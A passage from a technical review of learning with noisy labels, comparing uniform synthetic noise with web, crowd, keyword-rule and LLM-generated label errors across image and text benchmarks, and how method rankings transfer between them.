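| MentorMix | 70.9 (1) | 67.0 (1) | 3.9 |
| MentorNet | 61.8 (2) | 65.1 (5) | −3.3 |
| MixUp | 60.7 (3) | 66.0 (2) | −5.3 |
| Bootstrap | 60.1 (4) | 65.5 (4) | −5.4 |
| Dropout | 59.3 (5) | 65.7 (3) | −6.4 |
| S-Model | 58.7 (6) | 64.6 (7) | −5.9 |
| Standard training | 58.3 (7) | 64.9 (6) | −6.6 |

MentorNet falls from second to fifth, and its lead over standard training shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.2. This fits the known weakness of small-loss methods. Song and colleagues report that the losses of right and wrong labels overlap heavily under more realistic noise.

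The rankings still agree fairly well. Spearman's correlation, calculated from these averages, is 0.71. For the other three experiments it is 0.67 (Mini-ImageNet with pretraining), 0.75 (Stanford Cars with pretraining) and 0.85 (Stanford Cars from scratch). These correlations are well above the 0.00 to 0.38 for human labels on CIFAR-10, although each is based on only seven or eight methods.

MentorMix came first in all four experiments under uniform noise and in three of them under web noise, finishing half a point behind dropout in the fourth. Someone who chose it from the uniform results would have lost almost nothing on web noise, but would have expected a much bigger improvement than it gave. The order of the other methods on web noise is less certain, because all seven averages are within 2.4 points of each other and the published error ranges describe variation between noise rates, not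 between repeated runs.

### Early stopping and pretraining

Early stopping means ending training before the network memorises many wrong labels. Its potential benefit is the difference between peak and final accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet with 50% noise, the accuracy of standard training from scratch fell from a peak of 52.9% to 36.4% under uniform noise, and from 60.9% to 51.7% under web noise. On Stanford Cars with pretraining, accuracy dropped 14.7 points under uniform noise but only 1.7 under web noise.

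Jiang and colleagues conclude that early stopping may be less effective on web noise, especially when the classes are as similar as models of car. Their figures show an exception at lower noise rates. With networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet at 20% noise, accuracy fell by 8.0 points under web noise and 5.0 under uniform noise, so stopping early would have helped more with the web labels.

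Pretraining on ImageNet helped with both kinds of noise. On Stanford Cars, it raised the average peak accuracy of standard training from 53.8% to 70.0% with uniform noise and from 77.7% to 82.4% with web noise. Jiang and colleagues also compared seven network designs and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better after fine-tuning on noisy labels. With web noise, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. The correlation disappeared when they trained the same designs from scratch.

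The Mini-ImageNet results with pretraining are weaker evidence, because the pretrained network had already learned these classes from correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. They do show how much it matters when training stops. With 80% noise, standard training reached a peak accuracy of 76.1% on uniform noise and 76.3% on web noise, but by the end of training accuracy had fallen to 19.7% on uniform noise and 64.6% on web noise.

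### Why web noise does less damage

Uniform noise labels some pictures of ladybugs as other classes, so the network is trained on contradictory labels for the kind of picture in the test set. A picture of a fly labelled "ladybug" creates no such contradiction if the test set contains no flies. The network may learn to call flies ladybugs, but this doesn't lower its test accuracy.

*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) tested part of this explanation on CIFAR-10 by adding extra pictures with random labels to a clean training set. Pictures of things outside the ten classes did less damage as their number grew, while pictures from the ten classes kept lowering accuracy. When the original training set already had 40% uniform noise, adding many pictures from outside the ten classes raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that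 fitting these pictures uses up some of the network's capacity, which slows its memorisation of the other wrong labels.

That experiment added pictures without removing any good ones, whereas web noise in the benchmark replaces correct examples. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, came closer to the benchmark by replacing some CIFAR-100 images with unrelated ImageNet pictures and flipping labels on others. Standard training peaked at 46.0% accuracy with 60% of images replaced and 20% of labels flipped, and at 41.4% with 40% of each. The total noise rate was 80% both times, so the flips did more harm than the unrelated pictures. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) reports the same ranking of harm in an age-prediction task.

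Mislabelled web images may also teach the network something useful, because they tend to resemble the class they are labelled as. *Learning With Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (Iscen, 2022) compares networks trained on all the images in Mini-ImageNet with networks trained on only the correctly labelled ones. With 80% web noise, MixUp scored 43.7% when trained on all the images and 43.6% when trained on the correct ones alone, so removing the mislabelled images did not help. With 80% uniform noise, removing them raised the score from 21.0% to 46.9%.

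### Why remedies gain less

Jiang and colleagues describe web noise as less harmful but harder for current methods to overcome. The smaller harm explains much of the smaller gain, since a method can't restore accuracy that the noise never took away. Iscen's results let us separate how much harm the noise does from how much of that harm a method undoes. The paper's method, neighbour consistency regularisation (NCR), pulls each image's prediction towards those for images with similar features. The last column shows how much NCR recovered of the difference in accuracy between standard training on all images and on only the correctly labelled ones.

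| Noise | Standard, all images | NCR, all images | Standard, correct images only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 49.5 | 61.7 | 63.9 | 85% |
| 20% web | 55.3 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 88% |
| 40% uniform | 36.6 | 54.1 | 60.6 | 73% |
| 40% web | 49.5 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 74% |
| 80% uniform | 13.1 | 20.7 | 45.4 | 24% |
| 80% web | 36.4 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 88% |

At 40% noise, NCR gained 17.5 points on uniform noise and 6.6 on web noise, but it recovered about three quarters of the possible improvement in both cases. Its gain was smaller on web noise because that noise had done less damage, not because it was harder to overcome.

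Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, measured the same limit on the web-noise benchmark. Removing every wrong image raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.2% at 20% noise and from 38.5% to 46.2% at 80%. An existing detector based on small losses already reached 59.5% and 45.1%. Their own detector identified wrong images better but gave lower accuracy, because it also removed valuable pictures of the right object on a plain background.

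A second reason applies to methods that guess the correct labels. After uniform flips, every picture still belongs to one of the classes, so relabelling them all perfectly would restore the clean dataset. A picture of a fly has no correct label among the 100 classes, and the ladybug picture it replaced is gone. This probably helps explain why the best methods can reach higher accuracy on uniform noise than on web noise, as MentorMix did.

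Methods that allow for images outside the class list can do better. Albert and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that relabels images that seem to belong to another listed class and trains the network to be uncertain about those that seem to belong to none. On Mini-ImageNet with web noise, it reached 66.1% accuracy at a 50% noise rate and 55.3% at 80%, compared with 63.3% and 50.2% for MentorMix. It improved on standard training by 5.2 and 6.5 points, still far less than MentorMix did on uniform noise.

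### Later evidence from other web datasets

Iscen's experiments confirm, with a different network, that web noise does less damage than uniform noise and that robust methods bring smaller gains on it. They also give some support for using uniform noise to rank training methods. Across eight methods, Spearman's correlation between the uniform and web rankings is 0.93 at 20% noise, 0.90 at 40% and 0.26 at 80%. But the ranking without noise predicts the ranking at 40% web noise almost as well (0.88), so much of the agreement may come from methods that improve training in general.

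DivideMix, the safest choice on human labels, shows the risk of relying on uniform noise alone. In Iscen's tables, it beats standard training by 26 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. On Mini-ImageNet with web noise, it leads by only 1.4 points at 40% and trails by 5.0 at 20%. It also trails by 7.7 points on the noise-free version, so its settings may have suited that dataset poorly.

Few later papers repeat the side-by-side comparison. *CLIPCleaner* (2024), for example, uses the web-noise half of the benchmark but tests uniform noise on CIFAR, so the images differ as well as the noise.

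Large web datasets differ in how many of their mislabeled images show something outside the class list. Albert and colleagues checked three random samples of 2,000 images from mini-WebVision, the first 50 classes of a dataset collected by searching for ImageNet class names. About 70.3% of the labels were correct, 24.4% of the images showed something outside the list, and 5.3% belonged to another listed class. So more than four fifths of the errors were of a kind that uniform flips can't produce. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) argues that methods still pay too little attention to images from outside the class list.

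Clothing1M is an exception. It has 14 classes of clothing, and its labels come from the text that sellers wrote around their pictures, as *L_DMI* describes. Because the images come only from clothing shops, most of the mislabeled ones probably show a garment from another of the 14 classes. Albert and colleagues say this is why their 2021 method had less of an advantage there. With two networks, it scored 74.1%, behind DivideMix at 74.8%.

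The errors in Clothing1M aren't uniform either. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical test to show that real-world label noise is unlikely to depend only on the class. According to Song and colleagues, this test used Clothing1M.

### Why web noise is not annotator noise

A web search starts with a label and finds images for it, whereas an annotator chooses a label for a given image. A search can therefore return pictures whose true class is not on the list. A transition matrix can describe an annotator's errors, but it has no row for these pictures. Researchers would have to add an "other" class to represent the errors in mini-WebVision, and they would also need new pictures to simulate them.

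The two processes also tend to produce different mistakes. A search engine can return a picture of a fly for "ladybug" because the word appears beside it, an error that anyone looking at the picture would notice. Annotators are more likely to go wrong on pictures that are hard to classify. Some web errors do resemble human ones, though. Jiang and colleagues note that a Honda Civic is easier to confuse with a Honda Accord from the side than from the front.

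The image checks make the benchmark's errors even less like human ones. A web picture counted as wrongly labelled only if most of the people who saw it rejected its label. If a picture showed an Accord labelled "Civic" and most of them accepted the label, it counted as correct and never entered the pool of wrong images, even though annotators make just this kind of mistake.

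## Text experiments with real labelling errors

In most published comparisons on text, real labelling errors do more damage than uniform flips at the same rate, by up to 27 points. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite with web images. However, only some of the real errors in text come from people, because researchers often label text with keyword rules, databases or language models.

### Random and patterned disagreement

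Computational linguists debated this question before deep learning. Many trusted a dataset if its annotators reached a kappa of 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) argued in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that the type of disagreement matters more than the amount. They generated 3,000 examples with one feature and five possible labels, then corrupted the labels. They trained a neural network on 2,000 examples and tested it on the rest against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

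Random corruption had little effect on what the network learned, even at a very low kappa, and the network scored higher on the true labels than on the corrupted ones. But when the simulated annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, so testing against the same annotator's labels overstated its performance. This overstatement occurred only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, but could occur even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

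Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are correlated. A correlation means that the errors contain a pattern a model could learn, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the errors are random.

*Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) studies errors that fall only on hard examples. In its model, annotators always label easy examples correctly and flip a coin on hard ones. The damage is measured as the share of easy test examples that a classifier gets wrong because of the hard examples in its training data. For a linear classifier that makes as few training errors as possible, this share is at worst proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. With 10,000 examples, 15% of them hard, it could be about 1%.

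Finding that classifier takes too much computation on large datasets. With the voted perceptron, a practical algorithm that linguists often used, the damage can stay constant however much data there is. The proof describes a worst case, because it simplifies the algorithm and puts all the hard examples far from the class boundary on one side. It still shows that if each mistake on a distant example moves the boundary a long way, concentrated errors can do harm that more data doesn't remove, even when no wrong label is more common than the right one.

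### Six sets of errors in the same news sentences

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, compared real and simulated errors in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and marking each as a person, organisation, location or miscellaneous. They used 5,885 training sentences from CoNLL-03, a standard collection of news articles, with corrected labels from a later revision. Six other sets of labels cover the same sentences:

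- Expert contains the original annotations of the dataset.
- Crowd is a majority vote among crowdworkers.
- Crowd++ uses the correct label wherever at least one worker gave it, so it shows what a perfect way of combining their answers would achieve.
- Distant comes from matching names to databases such as Wikidata.
- Weak is a vote among 16 sources, including rules, name lists and existing models.
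- LLM comes from GPT-3.5, a large language model, with one worked example in its prompt.

The accuracy measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall (the share of true names found). The noise rate is 100 minus the F1 of the training labels, which is not quite the share of mislabelled examples.

For each set, the researchers made a uniform version and a class-dependent version, which copies the rates at which words of each class received each wrong label. They then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on every version. With clean labels, the model reached an F1 of 94.0.

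| Label set | Noise rate | F1, real errors | F1, class-dependent | Gap | F1, uniform | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 3.9 | 93.8 | 4.0 |
| Crowd++ | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 2.2 | 92.8 | 6.1 |
| Crowd | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 1.8 | 88.4 | 17.9 |
| Distant | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 3.7 | 90.0 | 19.3 |
| Weak | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | −2.8 | 91.7 | 25.8 |
| LLM | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 6.0 | 89.7 | 27.1 |
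| Average | | 74.4 | 76.9 | 2.5 | 91.1 | 16.7 |

The paper gives averages of 91.4 and 17.0 for uniform noise, slightly above what its six rows imply.

Uniform noise reproduced about 15% of the average damage, while class-dependent noise reproduced 87%. On CIFAR-10, matched noise reproduced between 16% and 41%. Class confusions therefore explain much more of the harm in the text experiments than on CIFAR-10, at least in the noisier sets.

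The reason may be that the crowd workers often missed names, which made up about 62% of their errors. A model trained on their labels found only 44.5% of the organisations in the test set, compared with 94.6% after training on clean labels. Synthetic noise with the workers' transition matrix also removes names at the same rates, whereas uniform noise spreads its errors over every wrong label and removes far fewer names.

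Simulated noise reproduced little of the effect of expert errors, even when it matched the experts' class confusions. This class-dependent noise lowered performance by 0.3 points, while the real errors lowered it by 4.2. Three quarters of the expert errors mark a name in the right place but give it the wrong type. The experts made few errors, and the same number scattered at random has almost no effect.

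Synthetic noise did more damage than real noise only on the Weak set. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because rules mislabel some names consistently and leave others correct, while random flips at the same rate affect every name in the class.

The class-dependent gaps are probably too small because the researchers matched the errors word by word, which left more whole names wrong in the synthetic sets than in the real ones. For Crowd, the noise rate was 41.3% in the synthetic set and 36.6% in the real one. For Distant, it was 39.2% in the synthetic set and 31.3% in the real one.

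### Early stopping

Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs instead of 10, and compared the model's predictions on the training sentences with both the noisy and the correct labels. With class-dependent noise, the predictions at first matched the correct labels more closely, and the model later fitted the wrong labels. With real errors, the predictions matched the noisy labels more closely from the start. They saw the same immediate fitting with German text, a smaller model and a model without pretraining.

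Early stopping can therefore help only a little. Even choosing the best epoch on the clean test set raised the average F1 over the clean set and the six noisy ones only from 77.2 to 77.8.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found a similar contrast with BERT, an early pretrained language model, in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*. They flipped labels in AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics. They also used news headlines in two African languages, Yorùbá and Hausa, labelled by keyword rules. For example, one rule labels a headline "Africa" if it mentions an African country or capital. They used a noisy validation set for early stopping. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

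| Dataset and errors | Clean labels | Noisy labels, full training | Noisy labels, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% uniform | 94.4 | 84.5 | 92.4 |
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 94.4 | 43.8 | 85.5 |
| Yorùbá, 33% keyword errors | 74.5 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Hausa, 50% keyword errors | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Early stopping recovered 42 points at 70% uniform noise but none on the Hausa data. BERT's robustness to uniform noise therefore depends heavily on stopping at the right time, and early stopping doesn't help with errors the model learns immediately.

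The table is weaker evidence about how much damage the noise does, because the datasets differ in more than their noise. AG-News has 108,000 training texts, while Yorùbá has 1,340 and Hausa 2,045. For at least one Hausa class, the correct label is not the most common one. Uniform noise at 50% could not cause this with five classes.

Building the true transition matrix (the rates at which classes are confused with each other) into the model raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9% on AG-News when 45% of labels were flipped to one other class, but in Hausa accuracy went from 47.0% to 46.6%. This suggests that the keyword errors in Hausa depend on the headline as well as its class, though the small training set may also explain the result.

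At 70% uniform noise, a wrong label had a higher loss than a right one in more than 90% of random pairs. Loss separated wrong labels from right ones much less well for the keyword errors, which weakens small-loss selection.

### Product listings from an online shop

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024), the largest text comparison, uses real labelling errors from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. The dataset has 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category. For example, one smartphone was listed under phone batteries.

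The researchers then flipped 15% of the correct labels in four ways: uniformly, to the next category in the list, to a neighbouring category in the shop's category tree, and according to the confusions of a trained classifier. The table shows results for standard training with XLM-RoBERTa.

| Training labels | Test accuracy | Share of the real damage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.85 | |
| Uniform noise | 71.97 | 26% |
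| Flip to next category | 71.92 | 26% |
| Flip to neighbouring category | 71.77 | 28% |
| Flip by classifier confusions | 70.75 | 37% |
| Real errors | 63.71 | 100% |

Even with 40% uniform noise, accuracy was 67.29%, so real errors did more damage at 15% than uniform flips did at 40%.

The models also learned to repeat the real mistakes. Rączkowska and colleagues counted how often a model predicted the same wrong label that a held-out title had been given. The share was close to zero for uniform noise and for flips to the next category, and 2% to 8% for the other two simulations. For real errors it was as high as 70%. The researchers call this memorisation, but the models must have learned the pattern from other listings, because they had never trained on these titles.

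Some of the error patterns are easy to recognise. Safety shoes are often labelled as ankle boots or put in other more general categories, and all-season tyres are labelled as summer tyres. As a result, specialised categories can have few correctly labelled examples, while popular ones can contain many products that belong elsewhere.

### How much the design of AlleNoise explains

The wrong and correct examples in AlleNoise come from different sources. The 74,094 errors came from customer complaints and clean-ups by the company's staff. The correct examples came from the most popular products in the same categories, because staff check popular listings closely. A model could learn that the titles of less popular products tend to go with certain wrong categories, which would make these errors easier to fit than uniform flips, which affect both groups equally.

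Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem with web images and checked it by building a version from a single source. AlleNoise has no such check. Randomly flipping labels on only the 74,094 products with real errors would show how much the choice of products matters.

The errors also cluster in a few categories. About 56% of the products are in categories with less than 5% noise, and 11% are in categories with more than 40%. Class-dependent noise could reproduce this pattern, but none of the four simulations did. The closest one follows a classifier's mistakes rather than those in the listings. AlleNoise therefore can't show how much of the 8.3-point gap between uniform and real noise would remain after matching the transition matrix. In the news sentences, matching removed most of the corresponding gap.

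The test set also affects the size of the measured loss. Its labels are correct, but about 15% of its products had been in the wrong category. A model that repeats the original mistake on 70% of these products gets at most 30% of them right. If a model trained on clean labels classifies them about as well as the others, the repeated mistakes alone account for more than half of the 11.1 points lost to real errors. A test set of popular products would probably have shown a smaller loss.

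Rączkowska and colleagues say that the 15% noise rate reflects the marketplace, but also that they sampled the catalogue to keep the noise at about that level. The rate therefore depends partly on their sampling, and it excludes errors that nobody noticed.

Real errors lowered the score by 11.4 points on the original Polish titles and by 11.1 on the machine-translated English ones, so translation doesn't explain the result. The evidence is good that these errors do more harm than uniform flips, but the size of the difference depends on how the researchers assembled the data.

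### Method rankings

Rączkowska and colleagues ran ten methods, including standard training, on every version of AlleNoise. They tuned the settings on both uniform and real noise, so a lack of tuning for real errors can't explain poor results. The table shows the change in accuracy from standard training, in percentage points.

| Method | Approach | Uniform | Neighbouring category | Classifier confusions | Real errors |
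|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Jensen–Shannon | Robust loss | 1.31 | −0.37 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Clipped cross-entropy | Puts a ceiling on the loss | 1.04 | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| Self-paced learning | Drops the highest losses | 0.59 | −4.20 | −5.17 | −4.61 |
| Co-teaching | Selection with two networks | 0.45 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| ELR | Early-learning regularisation | 0.18 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
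| MixUp | Blended examples | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Provably robust learning | Drops the largest gradients | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.37 | −2.05 |
| Pseudo-label selection | Corrected labels | −0.66 | −1.75 | −1.07 | −0.64 |
| Co-teaching+ | Selection where networks disagree | −2.59 | −3.10 | −2.02 | −2.65 |

The best method on each kind of synthetic noise gained about 1.3 points, but none of these gains carried over to real errors. Someone who chose the generalised Jensen–Shannon loss based on the uniform-noise results would have lost almost no accuracy but gained nothing over standard training.

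The ranking of all ten methods under uniform noise has a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with their ranking on real errors, calculated from the published accuracies. The correlation is 0.57 for flips to the next category, 0.71 for neighbouring categories and 0.65 for classifier confusions. The top five methods on real errors are within 0.1 points of each other, so their order means little. The correlations mostly reflect how well each simulation identifies the methods that fail.

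Self-paced learning ranked third under uniform noise but last on real errors. It also ranked last under all three class-dependent simulations. Provably robust learning caused a two-point loss on real errors that none of the simulations predicted. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that both methods discard examples from small categories, which have too few to lose.

Merdjanovska and colleagues ran the robust methods on the news benchmark only with real errors, so there is no ranking under simulated noise. Their results do show whether the methods rank similarly under different kinds of real error. For standard training and six robust methods, Spearman's correlation between the rankings on pairs of the six noisy sets ranges from −0.39 to 0.86, with a median of 0.14. Among the three human sets, it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39. Some of this disagreement is chance, since many scores are close and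 each is an average of three runs. Still, one simulation could hardly predict the ranking on all six sets when the rankings differ this much.

None of the six robust methods helped much. Meta self-refinement, in which one model relabels the data for another, had the best average F1 at 78.4, compared with 77.2 for standard training. Removing every sentence that contained an error gave 86.0. Continuing the training on 100 correctly labelled sentences gave 82.7, so relabelling a few sentences helped more than any of the six methods. On German text, most of the methods did worse than standard training.

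### Simulated human error on wikiHow

One benchmark, *NoisywikiHow*, appears to contradict the finding that real errors are more harmful. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) concluded from it that a model generalises much better under "real-world" noise than under uniform noise. The dataset has 89,143 steps from how-to articles in 158 categories, and the model must predict each step's category. For example, the step "Check calories on food packaging" belongs to "Losing Weight".

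No annotator made the errors in this benchmark. Wu and colleagues produced them in four steps:

1. They assigned each category to one of three supposed causes of human error: similar categories, lack of expert knowledge, and lapses of attention, which they applied to the rarest categories.
2. For each training step, they found the most similar step from a different category, using features from a language model.
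3. They treated the steps with the closest matches as the hard cases.
4. They replaced the text of the hardest cases with the matching text and left the label unchanged, until they reached the chosen noise rate.

Rączkowska and colleagues rightly object that the experiments injected synthetic errors into this dataset after cleaning had removed its real ones. The injection procedure also resembles the web-image benchmark more than annotation, because it changes the example instead of the label and can bring in text from outside the 158 categories.

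The accuracy figures don't clearly support the conclusion either. It is based on training curves over 20 epochs, which stay flatter under the imitated human errors, especially at high noise rates. Uniform noise may therefore do more harm when training runs too long, but in the main results it did less harm at the higher noise rates. With standard training, accuracy at a 10% noise rate was 60.3% under the imitated errors and 59.8% under uniform noise, and at 20% it was 58.9% under both. At 40% it was 54.6% under the imitated errors and 55.7% under uniform noise, and at 60% it was 49.8% and 51.5%.

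The benchmark is still useful for comparing methods under two kinds of simulated noise, uniform noise and imitated errors. SEAL, which corrects labels example by example, came first at every noise rate under both. Co-teaching gained 1.0 to 1.5 points under uniform noise, but between −0.6 and 0.1 points under imitated errors. At 40% noise, the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples separated well under uniform noise but overlapped heavily under imitated errors. Spearman's correlation between the rankings of seven methods under the two kinds of noise is 0.71, 0.32, 0.70 and 0.18 at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

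### Crowd labels at a chosen noise rate

Researchers can also control the noise rate while using answers that people actually gave. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) introduced errors into two datasets that had been annotated more than once, TweetNLP and SNLI, by using the extra crowd labels. The task in TweetNLP is to tag the part of speech of words in tweets, and the task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

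| Noise rate | Accuracy, TweetNLP | Accuracy, SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 83.8 |
| 30% | 73.0 | 82.0 |

At a 30% noise rate, crowd errors reduced performance by 18 points in one dataset and by 3 in the other, SNLI. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many SNLI labels were already ambiguous, so the replacement labels may not be wrong. SNLI also has about 30 times as many training examples as the other dataset, and 3 classes instead of 15. The experiment has no uniform-noise version, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between uniform and crowd noise, but a simulation that matched only the noise rate could not have predicted both results.

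The experiment also shows that a method that works on one realistic kind of noise may not work on another. CETA, which trains only on examples where two classifiers agree, performed best on the Yorùbá and Hausa keyword errors, gaining 3.4 and 2.3 points. On the crowd errors, it did worse than standard training at all three noise rates in both datasets, and no method gained more than about one point.

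How a method is implemented can matter as much as the noise. On the Hausa headlines, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues report an accuracy of 31.7% for co-teaching, while Agro and Aldarmaki report 48.1%. Standard training scored 47.0% in both papers, so co-teaching lowered accuracy by 15.3 points in the first and raised it by 1.1 points in the second.

### Labels from language models

Errors by language models produced the largest gaps in the news benchmark, 27.1 points with uniform noise and 6.0 with class-dependent noise. GPT-3.5 marked 11,349 names in text that contains 9,685, and nearly half of its errors came from marking words that aren't names. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but those could still do harm if they follow a pattern, as happened with the expert labels.

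*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested two remedies for errors in a language model's labels. One removes labels the model was unsure about, and the other combines several of its answers. They recovered only 60% to 75% of the accuracy lost by training on the model's labels instead of correct ones.

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares the class confusions of Llama-3-70b and GPT-4 with those of three kinds of simulated noise and 164 expert-written rules. Comparing class confusions can't show whether the errors fall on the same texts.

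## Simulators that make errors depend on the example

The class-confusion flips in AlleNoise, and those that Merdjanovska and colleagues copied from real errors in news text, determine how often one class becomes another but not which examples change. Several simulators also select which examples to mislabel. If one of them reproduced the errors of real annotators, researchers could have realistic noise at any rate without paying people to relabel a dataset. So far there is little evidence that any of them can. The usual measure of closeness to human labels mostly reflects the noise rate, and the simulators' developers have not checked whether methods rank the same way on simulated and human labels of the same images.

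### Flip probabilities computed from features

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from the idea that people recognise objects by their parts. In their model, each part has its own transition matrix, and an image's matrix is a weighted average of the matrices for its parts. But the noise in their experiments comes from a simpler procedure that doesn't use parts:

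1. Draw a flip rate for each image from a bell curve centred on the chosen noise rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. Draw a table of random weights for each true class.
3. Multiply the image's features by the table for its class, which gives a score for every label.
4. Set the true label aside and turn the other scores into probabilities that add up to the image's flip rate.
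5. Draw the image's label from these probabilities, keeping the true label the rest of the time.

The features affect only which wrong label an image gets. Similar images tend to get the same wrong label, as they do from people, but because the weights are random, that label need not be plausible. The flip rate doesn't depend on the image, so errors don't concentrate on difficult images, and a sharp photograph of a cat is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one. The variation in flip rates also has no effect when each image gets a single label, because drawing a rate at random and then flipping at that rate is equivalent to flipping at the average rate.

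Xia and colleagues tested ten existing methods, including standard training, on this noise and on Clothing1M. Co-teaching was 6.7 points more accurate than standard training on CIFAR-10 with 30% simulated noise, but 8.7 points less accurate on Clothing1M. The Spearman correlation between the methods' rankings on the two datasets, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.85 when the simulated rate is 40%, close to the estimated rate in Clothing1M. It is −0.09 at 30% and −0.24 at 20%. The high correlation at 40% may mean that the simulator is a good proxy when its noise rate matches the real one. This evidence is weak, though, because the images and networks also differ, and the labels in Clothing1M come from sellers' text, not from annotators.

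*Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) simulates a crowd of 300 annotators whose errors depend on the features of the image. The annotators form three groups of 100, and everyone in a group has the same transition matrix for a given image. Each image gets two labels on average. On CIFAR-10, training on the majority vote was 2.2 points better than training on every label at 10% noise, but 5.4 points worse at 50%. All the simulated annotators in an experiment have the same noise rate, whereas the differences between batches in CIFAR-10N suggest that real workers' noise rates vary a lot.

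Boundary noise makes the flip rate itself depend on the image. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, train a network on the official CIFAR labels and treat its class probabilities as the truth. For each image, let $m$ be the probability of the most likely class minus that of the second most likely. The label can flip only to the second class, with a probability proportional to one of three functions:

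$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2, \qquad 1 - m^3, \qquad 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(m + m^2 + m^3).$$

If the network gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and a 20% chance of being a dog, $m$ is 0.5 and the functions give 0.38, 0.88 and 0.71. If it gives one class a 100% chance, all three are zero. The researchers then multiply the flip probabilities by a constant to reach an overall noise rate of 35% or 70%.

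This noise resembles human errors more closely, since it mainly affects ambiguous images and swaps in a plausible wrong class. But these images are ambiguous to a network, and people may find different ones difficult. Wei and colleagues write that part-dependent noise, boundary noise and group-dependent noise (which has a different rate for each subpopulation) all rest on statistical assumptions that make theoretical results easier to derive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prove that their label-correction method works for a broad family of boundary noise, and test it on noise from that family.

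At 35% boundary noise on CIFAR-10, all five robust methods beat standard training under all three functions. At 70%, three of the five did worse than standard training under all three functions, a fourth did worse under two, and only the new method always did better. The theory of majority labels helps explain this, because an average flip rate of 70% requires at least 40% of the images to have a flip rate above one half. A learner that follows the most common label can then be right on at most 60% of the images. Standard training reached 42% to 46% accuracy at 70% boundary noise, and 64% when the researchers combined boundary noise with 60% uniform noise for an overall rate of at most 70%.

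### Classifiers in place of annotators

Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, use imperfect classifiers to produce the errors:

1. Split the training images roughly in half and keep the correct labels for one half.
2. Train a varied pool of classifiers on that half (ten of them for CIFAR-10).
3. Have every classifier label the other half.
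4. Pick one classifier's answer at random as the training label for each image.

The researchers raise the noise rate mainly by training the classifiers for less time. Pools trained for 80,000, 17,000 and 5,000 steps had error rates of 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4% on the CIFAR-10 test images. The main drawbacks are that half the images cannot be used in the experiment itself and that reaching a chosen noise rate takes trial and error.

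Gu and colleagues measured how close the simulated labels were to human labels on the CIFAR-10H images. They computed the total variation distance between the simulated and human label proportions for each image, and averaged the distances. Only 4.8% of the CIFAR-10H labels are wrong, so they first scaled up the human errors until the overall error rate matched that of the classifiers. They made the same comparison for uniform and class-dependent noise.

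| Simulated noise | Distance at 13.0% | Distance at 21.7% | Distance at 52.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Class-dependent | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Classifiers as annotators | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |

The classifiers came closest at every rate, but their distances were only 6% to 13% smaller than those of uniform noise. The class-dependent noise might have done better if Gu and colleagues had copied its transition matrix from the people instead of the classifiers.

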